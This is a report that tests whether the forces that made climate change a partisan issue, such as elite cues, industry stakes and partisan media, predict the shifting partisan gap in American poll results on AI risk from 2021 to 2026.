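# Whether the drivers of climate polarization predict partisan sorting over AI risk

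## How climate change became a partisan issue, and how to test the comparison

Americans divide by party over climate change more sharply than over almost any other public problem. Most Democrats see climate change as a serious danger caused by people, and most Republicans do not. Around 1990, soon after global warming entered national politics, supporters of the two parties were about equally worried about it. Their views diverged over the two decades after the 1997 Kyoto climate negotiations.

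Political scientists have studied at length how climate change became a partisan issue, and their explanations can now be tested on artificial intelligence (AI). Like climate change, AI is a technical, uncertain danger, and voters have to judge whether the risks exist, how serious they are, whether companies are moving too fast and what anyone should do. Polls showed Republicans more worried than Democrats until 2024, but by the autumn of 2026 Democrats were more worried, by margins that depend heavily on the question asked. If the forces that split Americans over climate also shape their views on AI, that reversal may be the start of a similar divide.

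### The climate record

Few Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect before the summer of 1988, when a severe drought and congressional hearings put it in the news. In 1990 Gallup asked people how much they personally worried about a list of environmental problems, and it repeated six of the items in the same words in 2000 and 2010. Guber (2013) compared the three polls in *A Cooling Climate for Change* and found virtually no difference between Democrats, independents and Republicans in 1990 on any of the six, including global warming. She then combined each person's answers into a score from 0 to 18. The estimated gap between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat of the same age, education, income, race and gender grew from about 1 point in 1990 to 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. The score also covers problems such as water pollution and the loss of rainforests, so it measures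 a split over the environment in general, but Guber found the pattern more pronounced on global warming.

Members of Congress, she notes, had always voted on environmental bills along party lines. For years their voters did not follow them.

That began to change in the autumn of 1997, for which researchers have unusually good evidence. On October 6, the Clinton administration held a televised White House conference to open its campaign for public support of a treaty limiting greenhouse gases, which governments were to sign at Kyoto in December. For *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) finished a telephone survey of 688 adults the day before the conference, then put the same questions to 725 other adults after the debate. Nationally, the share who thought the world was probably warming barely changed, from 77% to 79%.

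Strong partisans had moved further apart on both questions. The share of strong Democrats who believed that warming had been happening rose from 73% to 87%, while the share of strong Republicans barely changed (68%, then 69%). The share of strong Republicans who expected temperatures to rise in future fell from 66% to 55%, while strong Democrats barely shifted. The partisan gap, meaning the Democratic share minus the Republican share, thus grew from 5 points to 18 on past warming and from 9 to 22 on future warming. Strong partisans make up only a fraction of each sample, so each of these percentages is rough.

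Among ordinary party supporters the gap took longer to open. Gallup's *Partisan Differences Growing on a Number of Issues* (2017) dates the widening to the mid-2000s. It reports that the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried "a great deal" or "a fair amount" about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, when 89% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans worried. Writers sometimes apply these figures to "a great deal" alone, as the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula do in the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*.

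Another Gallup report, *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming* (Norman, 2017), gives nearly the same gap in 2017 for the stronger answer alone, 48 points (66% against 18%). For the two answers combined, however, it gives 90% and 36%, a gap of 54 points rather than 49. This discrepancy is smaller than the sampling error, which was ±7 points for each party in Norman's poll, or roughly ±10 for the difference between them. A partisan gap of a few points in one poll of that size therefore means very little.

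In Gallup's latest climate poll, from March 2026, 44% of U.S. adults worried a great deal about climate change, close to the record of 46%, while the share among Republicans fell to a new low of 6% (*Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*). Gallup also reported that month that a majority of Democrats worried a great deal, so the partisan gap was above 44 points. If Democrats were at their average since 2017, 69%, the gap would be 63 points.

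Two of Gallup's other questions show how much the gap between the parties has changed. The figures for 1998 and 2008 come from Guber and the others from Gallup's 2026 report. A negative gap means that more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer.

| Gallup question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of warming have already begun | 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
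| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Both parties contributed to the partisan gap in worry about climate change, though not always at the same time. Gallup attributes the gap's growth in the mid-2000s largely to rising skepticism among Republicans. Democrats account for most of the later growth. The share of Democrats who worry a great deal has averaged 20 points higher since 2017 than it did between 2009 and 2016, while the Republican average fell from 15% to 11%.

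Even a divide this wide varies with how pollsters word the question. The Pew Research Center found a 54-point gap on human causes in 2026 (75% against 21%), according to the National Center for Science Education's summary, *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). Gallup, which found a 62-point gap, asked people to choose between human pollution and natural changes, while Pew also let them answer that there was no solid evidence of warming or that they were not sure. The kind of question matters too, as in work from 1998 that Guber describes, where liberals and conservatives gave similar answers about how worried they were about the environment but differed more on policy.

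### What sorting means

Suppose two parties have 100 supporters each, and 45 people in each party worry about some danger. Some years later, 60 worry in one party and 30 in the other. The total is 90 out of 200 both times, so a poll that reported only the national figure of 45% would show no change, even though the partisan gap grew from 0 to 30 points. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about the danger, if 15 worried people move from the second party to the first and 15 unworried people move from the first to the second.

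Partisan sorting occurs when an opinion becomes more closely tied to party, whether or not the public as a whole changes its view or grows more extreme. Polarization, strictly, means that opinion moves toward opposite extremes. In the climate literature, "climate polarization" usually refers more loosely to the wide divide between the parties.

In *Long-Run Trends in Partisan Polarization of Climate Policy-Relevant Attitudes Across Countries*, Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan treat partisan polarization as "consolidation", in which attitudes line up with group membership. They separate it from dispersion (views spreading out) and bimodality (views clustering around two poles). They measure it as the proportion of the variation in people's answers that party support can account for, adjusted for the number of parties. In the toy example, that proportion rises from zero to about 9%, so much disagreement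 remains inside each party even when the gap between parties is 30 points.

Caldwell and his colleagues applied the measure to surveys from 36 countries between 1993 and 2020. Partisan polarization grew substantially in the United States, other English-speaking countries and much of Western Europe, but not elsewhere. Existing disagreements had become more closely tied to party support, much as in the example, while changes in how much people disagreed overall did not explain the pattern well. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, found a similar pattern in American totals. National opinion had stalled because growing belief and concern among Democrats offset declines among Republicans.

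### The five drivers

Researchers credit five drivers with tying climate opinion to party. One is the elite cue, a signal from a politician or other prominent figure. Most people have no settled view on a technical question, so they adopt the position of leaders they trust or move away from one they associate with the other side. Another driver is industry stakes. Coal, oil and related companies stood to lose directly from limits on emissions, which gave them a strong reason to organize and pay for opposition. A third is partisan media, which gave different audiences different accounts of the problem and spread elite cues.

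Populist framing presents an issue as a conflict between ordinary people and a self-serving elite. Opponents of climate policy could cast scientists, officials and wealthy campaigners as that elite. The last driver is issue ownership, the public's settled belief that one party cares more about an issue or handles it better. Once voters see the environment as a Democratic issue, a Republican who expresses concern about it may seem to be conceding something to the other side.

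Egan and Mullin's list only partly overlaps with this one. It includes the long collaboration between fossil fuel companies and the conservative movement. It also includes geography, since Republican voters are concentrated in jobs and places that rely on carbon-intensive industries, and the proposed remedies, since taxes and regulation had divided Americans by ideology long before anyone applied them to carbon. A person who dislikes the remedy may come to doubt that the problem is serious, which psychologists call solution aversion. These explanations both add to the five drivers and compete with them.

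### The test

Resemblances between AI and climate change are easy to find and prove little. A driver of climate polarization should carry weight in a forecast about AI if it passes three tests.

1. It was at work before the climate gap opened or widened.
2. It is present for AI, in a form that reaches voters.
3. Opinion on AI has moved in the direction the driver implies, at the time it implies and among the people it implies.

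Strong partisans diverged on climate change in the autumn of 1997, and the gap among party supporters in general began to grow in the mid-2000s. A factor that first appeared in 2009 could therefore have deepened the divide but not started it.

The Kyoto debate is a fair example of a case that passes the test on direction, timing and people. President Clinton and Vice President Gore pushed for action on climate change, prominent Republicans expressed skepticism, and within months strong Democrats and strong Republicans had divided the same way as their leaders. AI would fail the test on timing if Democratic voters grew more worried the year before Democratic politicians started warning about it, because the politicians would then probably be following the voters.

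It is harder to predict whose views will shift. In the 2010 data, Guber found that Democrats who said they understood global warming well worried far more than other Democrats, while Republicans who said so worried less than other Republicans. If party cues work the same way on AI, the partisan gap should be widest among people who feel well informed about it. But Krosnick's team had found that the 1997 debate most affected people who knew little about the subject, which makes this prediction less certain.

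Each of the five drivers predicts which party will be more worried only once we know which leaders have spoken, whose side the companies have taken and whom voters regard as the elite, so none inherently points to Democrats. On AI, the drivers may well point in opposite directions. If a driver is clearly present and opinion has not moved, that is evidence against the driver, unless salience (how much an issue matters to people, as distinct from which side they take) is still so low that few voters have noticed the cue.

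Even a driver that meets every criterion has only modest evidence behind it. Climate is a single case, and people choose it for comparison because it became partisan. Issues on which politicians fought and companies spent heavily, but voters did not divide by party, might suggest a different conclusion. Worse, the climate drivers all appeared at once. In the last three months of 1997, the president campaigned, Republicans responded, businesses bought advertisements and radio hosts joined the argument, while the number of television news stories Krosnick and colleagues counted rose to 224, from 12 in the previous three months. They interpret the result as citizens taking cues from the leaders they trust. That is plausible, but two surveys, one before these events and one after, are not enough to separate the effect of the leaders from that of the advertisers or broadcasters.

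Scholars who have studied the longer record also disagree. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway blame a misinformation campaign by industry groups and conservative think tanks. Merkley and Stecula, in an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, argue that Republican voters were reacting in large part against prominent Democrats who called for action. One would look for signs of a split over AI in the AI companies' spending if the historians are right, and in what Democratic politicians say if Merkley and Stecula are.

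A match could also be a coincidence. Gallup found that between the early 2000s and 2017 the partisan gap grew by more than 20 points on gun laws, immigration and the government's responsibility for health coverage as well, though it hardly changed on same-sex marriage or marijuana. Opinion on AI might split along party lines as part of that general trend, without any of the five drivers having a specific effect on it. For these reasons, the test is better at ruling out drivers than at confirming them.

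### A forecast from 2017

In December 2017, before most voters had given AI much thought, the news site Axios asked two academics whether it would polarize Americans, for an article titled *Could robots make us even more polarized?* Dan Kahan, a Yale professor, had found through his Cultural Cognition Project that more conservative people were slightly more concerned about the risks of AI. He nonetheless called AI a "wild card" and did not think its politics worth worrying about yet. Hans Noel of Georgetown University was more inclined to expect a split, saying that new issues "usually get drawn into partisan or ideological debates" or else excite no one. Both men thought it hard to predict which party would take which side, in Noel's view because any new policy might have winners and losers on both sides of the political divide.

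## The partisan gap on AI risk from 2021 to 2026

Kahan observed in 2017 that more conservative people were slightly more concerned about AI, which fits the party figures from a few years later. Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2026, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans.

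### Pew's yearly question

The table shows the share of each group that felt more concerned than excited. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as supporters of that party.

| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 38% | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 51% | 46% | 55% | −9 |
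| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% | 7 |

Concern rose by 14 points nationally between 2022 and 2023, almost equally in both parties, so the gap barely moved. Since then, concern has fallen 10 points among Republicans and risen 10 points among Democrats, which moved the gap from −13 to 7. The two changes cancelled out, so the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52%.

The Republican share changed first, falling by 4 points in 2024 and 5 in 2025, then by only 1 in 2026. The Democratic share did not change in 2024 and rose by 5 points in each of the next two years. Sampling error could explain part of any one of these changes, but their order matters for testing the five drivers. Whatever lowered concern among Republicans had most of its effect by June 2025, and whatever raised it among Democrats took effect after the 2024 survey.

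Opinion on AI became less tied to party between 2023 and 2025, then began to align with party in the opposite direction, so only the change from 2025 to 2026 counts as partisan sorting in the strict sense. Party was a better predictor of people's feelings toward AI in 2023, when the gap was 13 points, than in 2026, when it was 7 points the other way. A simple version of the measure that Caldwell and his colleagues used on climate shows the same pattern. If the parties are of equal size, party accounted for about 1.7% of the variation in people's answers in 2023, practically none in 2025 and about 0.5% in 2026.

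Most of the change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Among liberal Democrats, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, and among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. Pew found no significant change since 2023 among moderate and conservative Democrats or among moderate and liberal Republicans. In 2023, the share among liberal Democrats was almost the same as the 46% among all Democrats. If liberals make up about half the party, their 18-point rise would by itself raise the Democratic figure by about 9 points, nearly all of the party's increase.

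Climate opinion also divided first among strong partisans. The parallel is loose because Pew grouped people by ideology rather than by strength of party attachment, and a committed liberal may be only weakly attached to the Democratic Party.

Between 2023 and 2026, Republicans who stopped being mainly concerned about AI mostly became equally concerned and excited. The share of Republicans who felt both equally rose from 31% to 40%, while the share who were mainly excited rose from 9% to 10%. More Democrats became mainly concerned, as the share who felt both equally fell from 40% to 34% and the share who were mainly excited fell from 12% to 9%.

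Because of the large middle category, Pew's series also tracks the general mood toward AI better than it tracks beliefs about AI's dangers. Respondents weigh two feelings about AI in daily life, so a Republican who became more excited about AI but stayed just as afraid of it would move from "more concerned" to "equally concerned and excited".

### Expected job losses

Pew's question about employment is closer to measuring a belief about harm. The partisan gap on this question also reversed, but almost all of the change was among Democrats. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, a gap of −12 points. In 2026, the figures were 68% and 75%, a gap of 7 points. Because Republican opinion barely changed, the national figure rose from 64% to 71%. The share of Democrats who thought AI would make little difference to the number of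 jobs fell from 16% to 8%.

In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released a few months earlier in March, a similar share of adults (7 in 10) thought AI would cut jobs.

Republicans became less worried about AI in daily life but not noticeably more optimistic about AI and work. A driver that made Republicans friendlier to AI in general should have shifted both answers, whereas one that led them to associate AI with a particular benefit could have shifted only the first. Democrats grew more negative on both questions, which is more consistent with a general turn against the technology.

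### How large a gap has to be

A seven-point gap is small, and whether it is meaningful depends on how many people in each party answered. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, includes those numbers for its own survey. The center surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel between June 16 and July 19, 2026. Of the 643 Democrats, 41% thought AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years would be negative, compared with 36% of the 515 Republicans, a gap of 5 points.

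The 95% margin of error for a gap between two groups is

1.96 × √( d × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and d is the design effect. The design effect allows for the precision a pollster loses by weighting the sample to match the population. Annenberg puts it at 1.67 for this survey.

1. For Democrats, 0.41 × 0.59 / 643 = 0.000376.
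2. For Republicans, 0.36 × 0.64 / 515 = 0.000447.
3. The sum is 0.000824, and multiplying by 1.67 gives 0.001375.
4. The square root is 0.0371, and 1.96 times that is 0.073, or about 7 points.

The interval thus runs from −2 to 12 points. Democrats may have been much more negative than Republicans about AI's effect on the country, or the parties may not have differed at all. The calculation is approximate because it applies the whole sample's design effect to each party and starts from rounded percentages, but a 5-point gap would still not be statistically significant in a more exact version.

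In the same survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on employment and jobs. The margin of error for this 16-point gap is again about 7 points, giving an interval of 9 to 23 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to sampling error alone.

Pew's samples are larger. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. If about 2,200 of them supported each party, and if Annenberg's design effect is a fair guide, the margin of error for a gap between the parties would be about 4 points. The 1-point gap in 2025 is within that margin, so it is consistent with the parties being level. The 7-point gap in 2026 is outside it if Pew's sample was similar in size, though the true gap could be as small as 3 points.

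Annenberg had also asked about AI's impact on the country in February and March, when the gap was 7 points (45% against 38%). It found no sign that the parties moved apart between the spring and the summer. Most of the respondents, 1,241 people, took part both times, and the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place relative to everyone else. Careless answering explains some of the shortfall, but many Americans evidently had no firm view of what AI would do to the country, so elite cues could still shape their opinions.

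### How the gap varies with the question

Pollsters who ask more directly about danger have found partisan gaps ranging from 1 point to 24. The smallest come from a University of Wisconsin–Madison web survey of 2,519 adults, conducted from October 7 to 16, 2025. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report that about 85% of each party thought AI would be "somewhat risky" or worse for society, on a five-step scale. They conclude that AI "continues to be a relatively nonpartisan issue". The report is dated June 2026, but it describes opinion in October 2025, four months after Pew had found the parties level.

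The largest gap, 24 points, is from an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious. A week later, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a 22-point gap between the parties, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points for the whole sample. When YouGov asked about speed in the spring, the gap was only 5 points (YouGov, 2026).

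| Answer | Survey | Dates | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | Eom and colleagues | Oct. 7–16, 2025 | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| AI is risky for society (top two of five steps) | Eom and colleagues | Oct. 7–16, 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI's impact on the U.S. will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
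| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | Sept. 18–21, 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov | May 29–June 1, 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28, 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| AI's impact on jobs will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 66% | 50% | 16 |

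The partisan gap is smaller on whether AI is risky than on how serious the risk is, but part of this difference is arithmetic. When 85% of the public accepts a statement, there is little room for a gap. If worry about AI follows a bell curve in each party, with the Democratic curve shifted toward more worry, a shift large enough to produce YouGov's 24-point gap (53% to 29%) would produce a gap of only about 15 points on a statement that 85% of people accept.

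But Eom and her colleagues found a gap of 1 point, not 15. They too had in effect asked about seriousness, since respondents chose a level of risk, and 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the two highest. Either opinion changed in the 11 months between their survey and YouGov's poll, or the two surveys differ in some other way that affects the result. The contrast between them is therefore poor evidence that the kind of question affects the size of the gap.

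Comparisons within a single survey are better evidence, because the dates and the respondents are the same. In Annenberg's summer survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect a negative impact from AI in each of the six areas it covered. The gap was 9 points on personal privacy and on children's safety online, 12 on the accuracy of news, 13 on education, 16 on jobs and 21 on the environment. All six exceed the 5-point gap on AI's overall impact. The margins of error are about 7 points, so areas with similar gaps can't be reliably ranked, but the difference between the largest and smallest gaps is unlikely to be due to chance.

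Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to worry about their own work. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Slightly more Republicans than Democrats were not working, but the gap remains among people who said they were either worried or not worried, at 48% and 31%.

Fear of losing control of AI seems to be less partisan. In the same AP-NORC poll that found a 22-point gap on speed, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. About 8 in 10 adults called that extremely or very important, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times. But the question was about what the government should do, and someone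 may want AI kept under control without thinking it likely to escape.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about that fear more directly. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS on September 16–18, finishing on the day its Economist poll began. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. CBS wrote that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". That is a general description of the results, not a measured gap, so it does not contradict the 24-point gap in the Economist poll, but it would be hard to apply to views on climate change.

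In YouGov's poll of May 29–June 1, only 22% of Americans agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people, and 50% disagreed. YouGov adapted the statement from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky but did not tell respondents whose view it was. More than half of Democrats call AI's risks "very serious", but most of them probably have something other than extinction in mind.

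Opinion on AI also differs more by age and by use of AI than by party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. That gap was 17 points, while the gap between the parties was 5. The gap between people who had not used AI in the past month and those who used it often was 25 points (54% against 29%). Eom and her colleagues found a similar age divide the previous autumn, when 57% of people aged 18 to 25 and 44% of those 65 and over put AI in the two highest categories of risk for society.

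Independents do not always fall between the parties on AI, although one would expect them to if the issue were thoroughly partisan. They did in YouGov's September poll, but in Annenberg's survey they were the most negative group about AI's impact on the country, at 46%, though the survey included only 157 of them. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters on April 17–20, 64% of independents had an unfavorable view of AI, slightly more than the 61% of Democrats.

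### Why figures from different pollsters do not form a trend

YouGov found a 5-point partisan gap on the speed of AI development at the start of June 2026, and AP-NORC found a 22-point gap at the end of September. Read as a trend, these figures would mean the gap more than quadrupled in four months.

Chance alone probably does not explain the difference. YouGov's poll had 1,604 respondents and a margin of error of ±3.5 points (Economist/YouGov, 2026). If each party made up about a third of the sample, the margin for the gap between the parties was about 8 points. AP-NORC's margin can be roughly estimated from its July poll, which included 530 Democrats and 379 Republicans, with margins of ±5.4 and ±6.0 points (AP-NORC, 2026). Together, these imply a margin of about 8 points for the gap. The September sample was nearly twice as large, so its margin should be about 6. The gaps in the two polls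 differ by 17 points, with a combined margin of about ±10.

The pollsters' methods differ, though. AP-NORC recruits its panel by probability sampling, while YouGov selects respondents from an opt-in panel to be representative of the country (YouGov 2026, describing a July poll). In July, AP-NORC also counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it, as Pew does. YouGov reports independents as a separate group. Leaners are often less committed than people who name a party, so counting them as members tends to narrow a gap. That would make the contrast harder to explain, since AP-NORC's gap is the larger one.

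Answer options also matter, because people with no opinion can be counted differently depending on the pollster. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a survey of February 17–23, found that 16% of adults said they were not sure and 19% thought the pace was about right. In AP-NORC's poll, almost everyone chose one of the three speeds, and 27% picked "about right". Differences in answer options cannot account for much here, because 94% of Republicans in YouGov's poll had already said that AI was advancing too quickly or at about the right pace.

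Most of the discrepancy is among Republicans. YouGov found 66% of them saying "too quickly" and AP-NORC found 54% saying "too fast", while the Democratic figures, 71% and 76%, are much closer. Republican opinion may really have shifted over the summer, but one pollster would need to repeat its own question to find out. Even then, small changes can mislead. The national share on a "similar question" in YouGov's poll of May 9–11 was 71%, 6 points higher than three weeks later, but this difference is not good evidence that the public had become less concerned.

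Balara (2025) reported a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage its risks, and advancing rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 preferred caution, and Democrats were more likely to do so than Republicans. This suggests that Democrats were already the more cautious party before 2026. But the question mixes worry about AI with worry about China, so its results should not be plotted in the same trend as those from a question about speed alone.

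Pew's annual question, its jobs question and Annenberg's two surveys are the best evidence of change, because in each case the same pollster asked about the same subject more than once. The other polls show only how wide the gap was on one question in one week. All of these polls predate the November 2026 midterm election.

### The AI gap beside the climate gap

By one calculation, the parties are switching positions on AI faster than they moved apart on climate. The partisan gap in Pew's AI surveys shifted by 20 points from 2023 to 2026, or almost 7 points a year. In Gallup's surveys, the gap on whether the effects of global warming had begun shifted by 36 points from 1998 to 2008, or less than 4 points a year. Gallup's gap on worry about climate change grew by about 2 points a year from 2000 to 2017.

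Starting the comparison in 2023 makes the partisan gap on AI appear to have moved unusually fast. Measured from 2021, the gap in Pew's surveys moved about 4 points a year, close to the faster of the two climate figures. Climate opinion also moved quickly at times, notably among strong partisans in the autumn of 1997. Most of the movement on AI consisted of Republicans losing their lead in concern, and Democrats have been the more concerned party for little more than a year.

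Pew's 7-point gap is half of what Gallup found on climate worry in 2000. The gaps of 22 and 24 points on speed and seriousness are closer to the 20-point partisan gap in 2001 over whether human activity was the main cause of warming. The paired questions differ, though. Gallup's questions about causes and effects concern matters of fact, on which a partisan can reject the problem altogether, whereas a judgment that AI is moving too fast depends partly on how fast one would like it to move. Among the AI polls, the Wisconsin question is the closest to one about whether the danger exists, and its 1-point gap in October 2025 is similar to Gallup's −1 in 1998.

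Republicans have also stayed far more worried about AI than about climate change. In March 2026, 6% of them told Gallup they worried a great deal about the climate. Six months later, 29% called AI's risks very serious, and 54% thought AI was developing too fast.

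## Cues from party leaders

Pew found that Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in 2024 but about as worried in June 2025. Between those surveys, Donald Trump won the presidency and began promoting AI from the White House. Many researchers think politicians drove the partisan split on climate change, so Trump's enthusiasm is an obvious possible cause of the change in opinion on AI.

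### How a cue works

When a politician takes a position, news outlets report it and identify the politician's party. People who follow politics tend to adopt the position if they support that party and reject it if they support the other. People who pay little attention may never hear about it, so they keep the opinion they had.

Guber's review, *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), describes cues as shortcuts people use to make decisions, especially on issues like climate change that are hard to judge for oneself. She warns that these shortcuts are often unreliable.

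People can reject climate change simply by taking cues from party leaders. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) retells the story of Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who called climate change "hooey" for his first six years in the House. He later admitted that he hadn't looked into the science and knew only that Al Gore was for it.

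If Republicans follow Trump on AI, their concern about it should fall. Concern should rise among Democrats if they reject his position, even if Democratic leaders say nothing about AI.

### What the climate studies found

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of national concern. They compared it with five possible influences: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, elite cues, and campaigning by advocacy groups on both sides. Elite cues and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Weather had no effect and scientific information had very little. Media coverage also had an effect, but coverage itself depended largely on the economy and on what politicians were doing.

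The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change* reports that the two strongest influences on public concern about climate change were statements by Democrats in Congress, which raised it, and Republican roll-call votes, which lowered it. The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010. Republican voting against environmental measures reached a record level during that decline, but the country was also in a deep economic slump, so it is hard to know how much of the decline politicians caused.

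Brulle and his colleagues had only 36 observations from nine years of quarterly data, and their result depends on the method of analysis. When they allowed concern in one quarter to help predict concern in the next, none of their factors remained statistically significant. They argue that this check is wrong for data like theirs because it can hide real effects. Their measure also covers the whole public, so it can't show whether the parties moved apart.

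In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) used nearly 200 polls to track climate skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986, and software to measure how often party leaders' positions appeared in the news. Cues from Democrats were the most consistent predictor of skepticism, both in the public as a whole and among Republicans. According to Big Think's account of the study, these cues came before the changes in opinion, and changes in opinion did not predict later cues.

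Politicians' statements came before voters' skepticism, which makes it less likely that politicians were simply following voters, though some other event could have prompted both. To test the effect directly, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment with 3,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online for pay. Participants read about the scientific consensus on climate change along with a cue from a Democrat or a Republican. The results supported the finding from the polls, although Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample of Americans.

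The two polling studies had different findings about Democratic politicians. One found that their statements raised national concern, and the other found that their appearances in the news were associated with more skepticism. Both findings could be true, because the studies cover different years and average worry about warming can rise while a minority grows more doubtful of the science. But the effect of a Democratic warning on the public as a whole is uncertain. Still, both studies support the view that politicians' positions matter.

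Experiments isolate that effect better. In 2014, Van Boven and colleagues described a climate policy to a national panel of 1,056 people. Some read about a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits, and others about a carbon tax offset by cuts in other taxes. The researchers also randomly varied whether people read that House Democrats had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, or the reverse. The table shows average support on a scale from −3 to 3, with the two policies combined.

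| Who proposed the policy | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats | 1.45 | −0.07 | 1.52 |
| House Republicans | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Changing the party label removed almost all of the difference between Democrats and Republicans. The label had about the same effect on both policies, even though cap-and-trade is more closely associated with Democrats and a tax of this kind with conservatives. It also affected how many people agreed to email their representative in support of the policy. When Democrats proposed it, 43% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans agreed. When Republicans proposed it, 30% of each party agreed.

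Participants expected the other party to be more partisan than it was. They guessed that Republicans would rate a Democratic policy at −0.82, when the actual average was close to neutral. Van Boven and colleagues argue that this expectation makes the divide worse, because people are reluctant to support a policy they think their own side opposes.

The experiment has two limits that matter for AI. In each version, one party proposed the policy and the other opposed it, so the results can't separate following one's own leaders from rejecting the other side's. The researchers also measured belief in climate change before showing anyone a party label, so the results show that cues can change support for a policy, but not whether cues change how dangerous people think the problem is.

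The best evidence on beliefs comes from *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017), which compared conservatives' doubts about climate change with their doubts about evolution, another subject on which scientists agree. Conservatives' exposure to political news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their skepticism about climate change, but it had no influence on their views about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, news exposure should not matter so much more for climate change than for evolution.

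Cues can also make people more receptive to a warning. For *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 people an appeal about the dangers of climate change and attributed it to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. The appeal could be more effective when attributed to Republican or military leaders. Republicans who warn about AI might therefore keep their own voters worried, regardless of what Trump says.

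### What leaders have said about AI

For several years, politicians gave voters few party cues on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, attributes early bipartisan support for AI policy partly to the absence of established partisan cues. Republican local officials were still less supportive of AI regulation than Democratic ones in surveys from 2022 and 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

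In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later he ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future.

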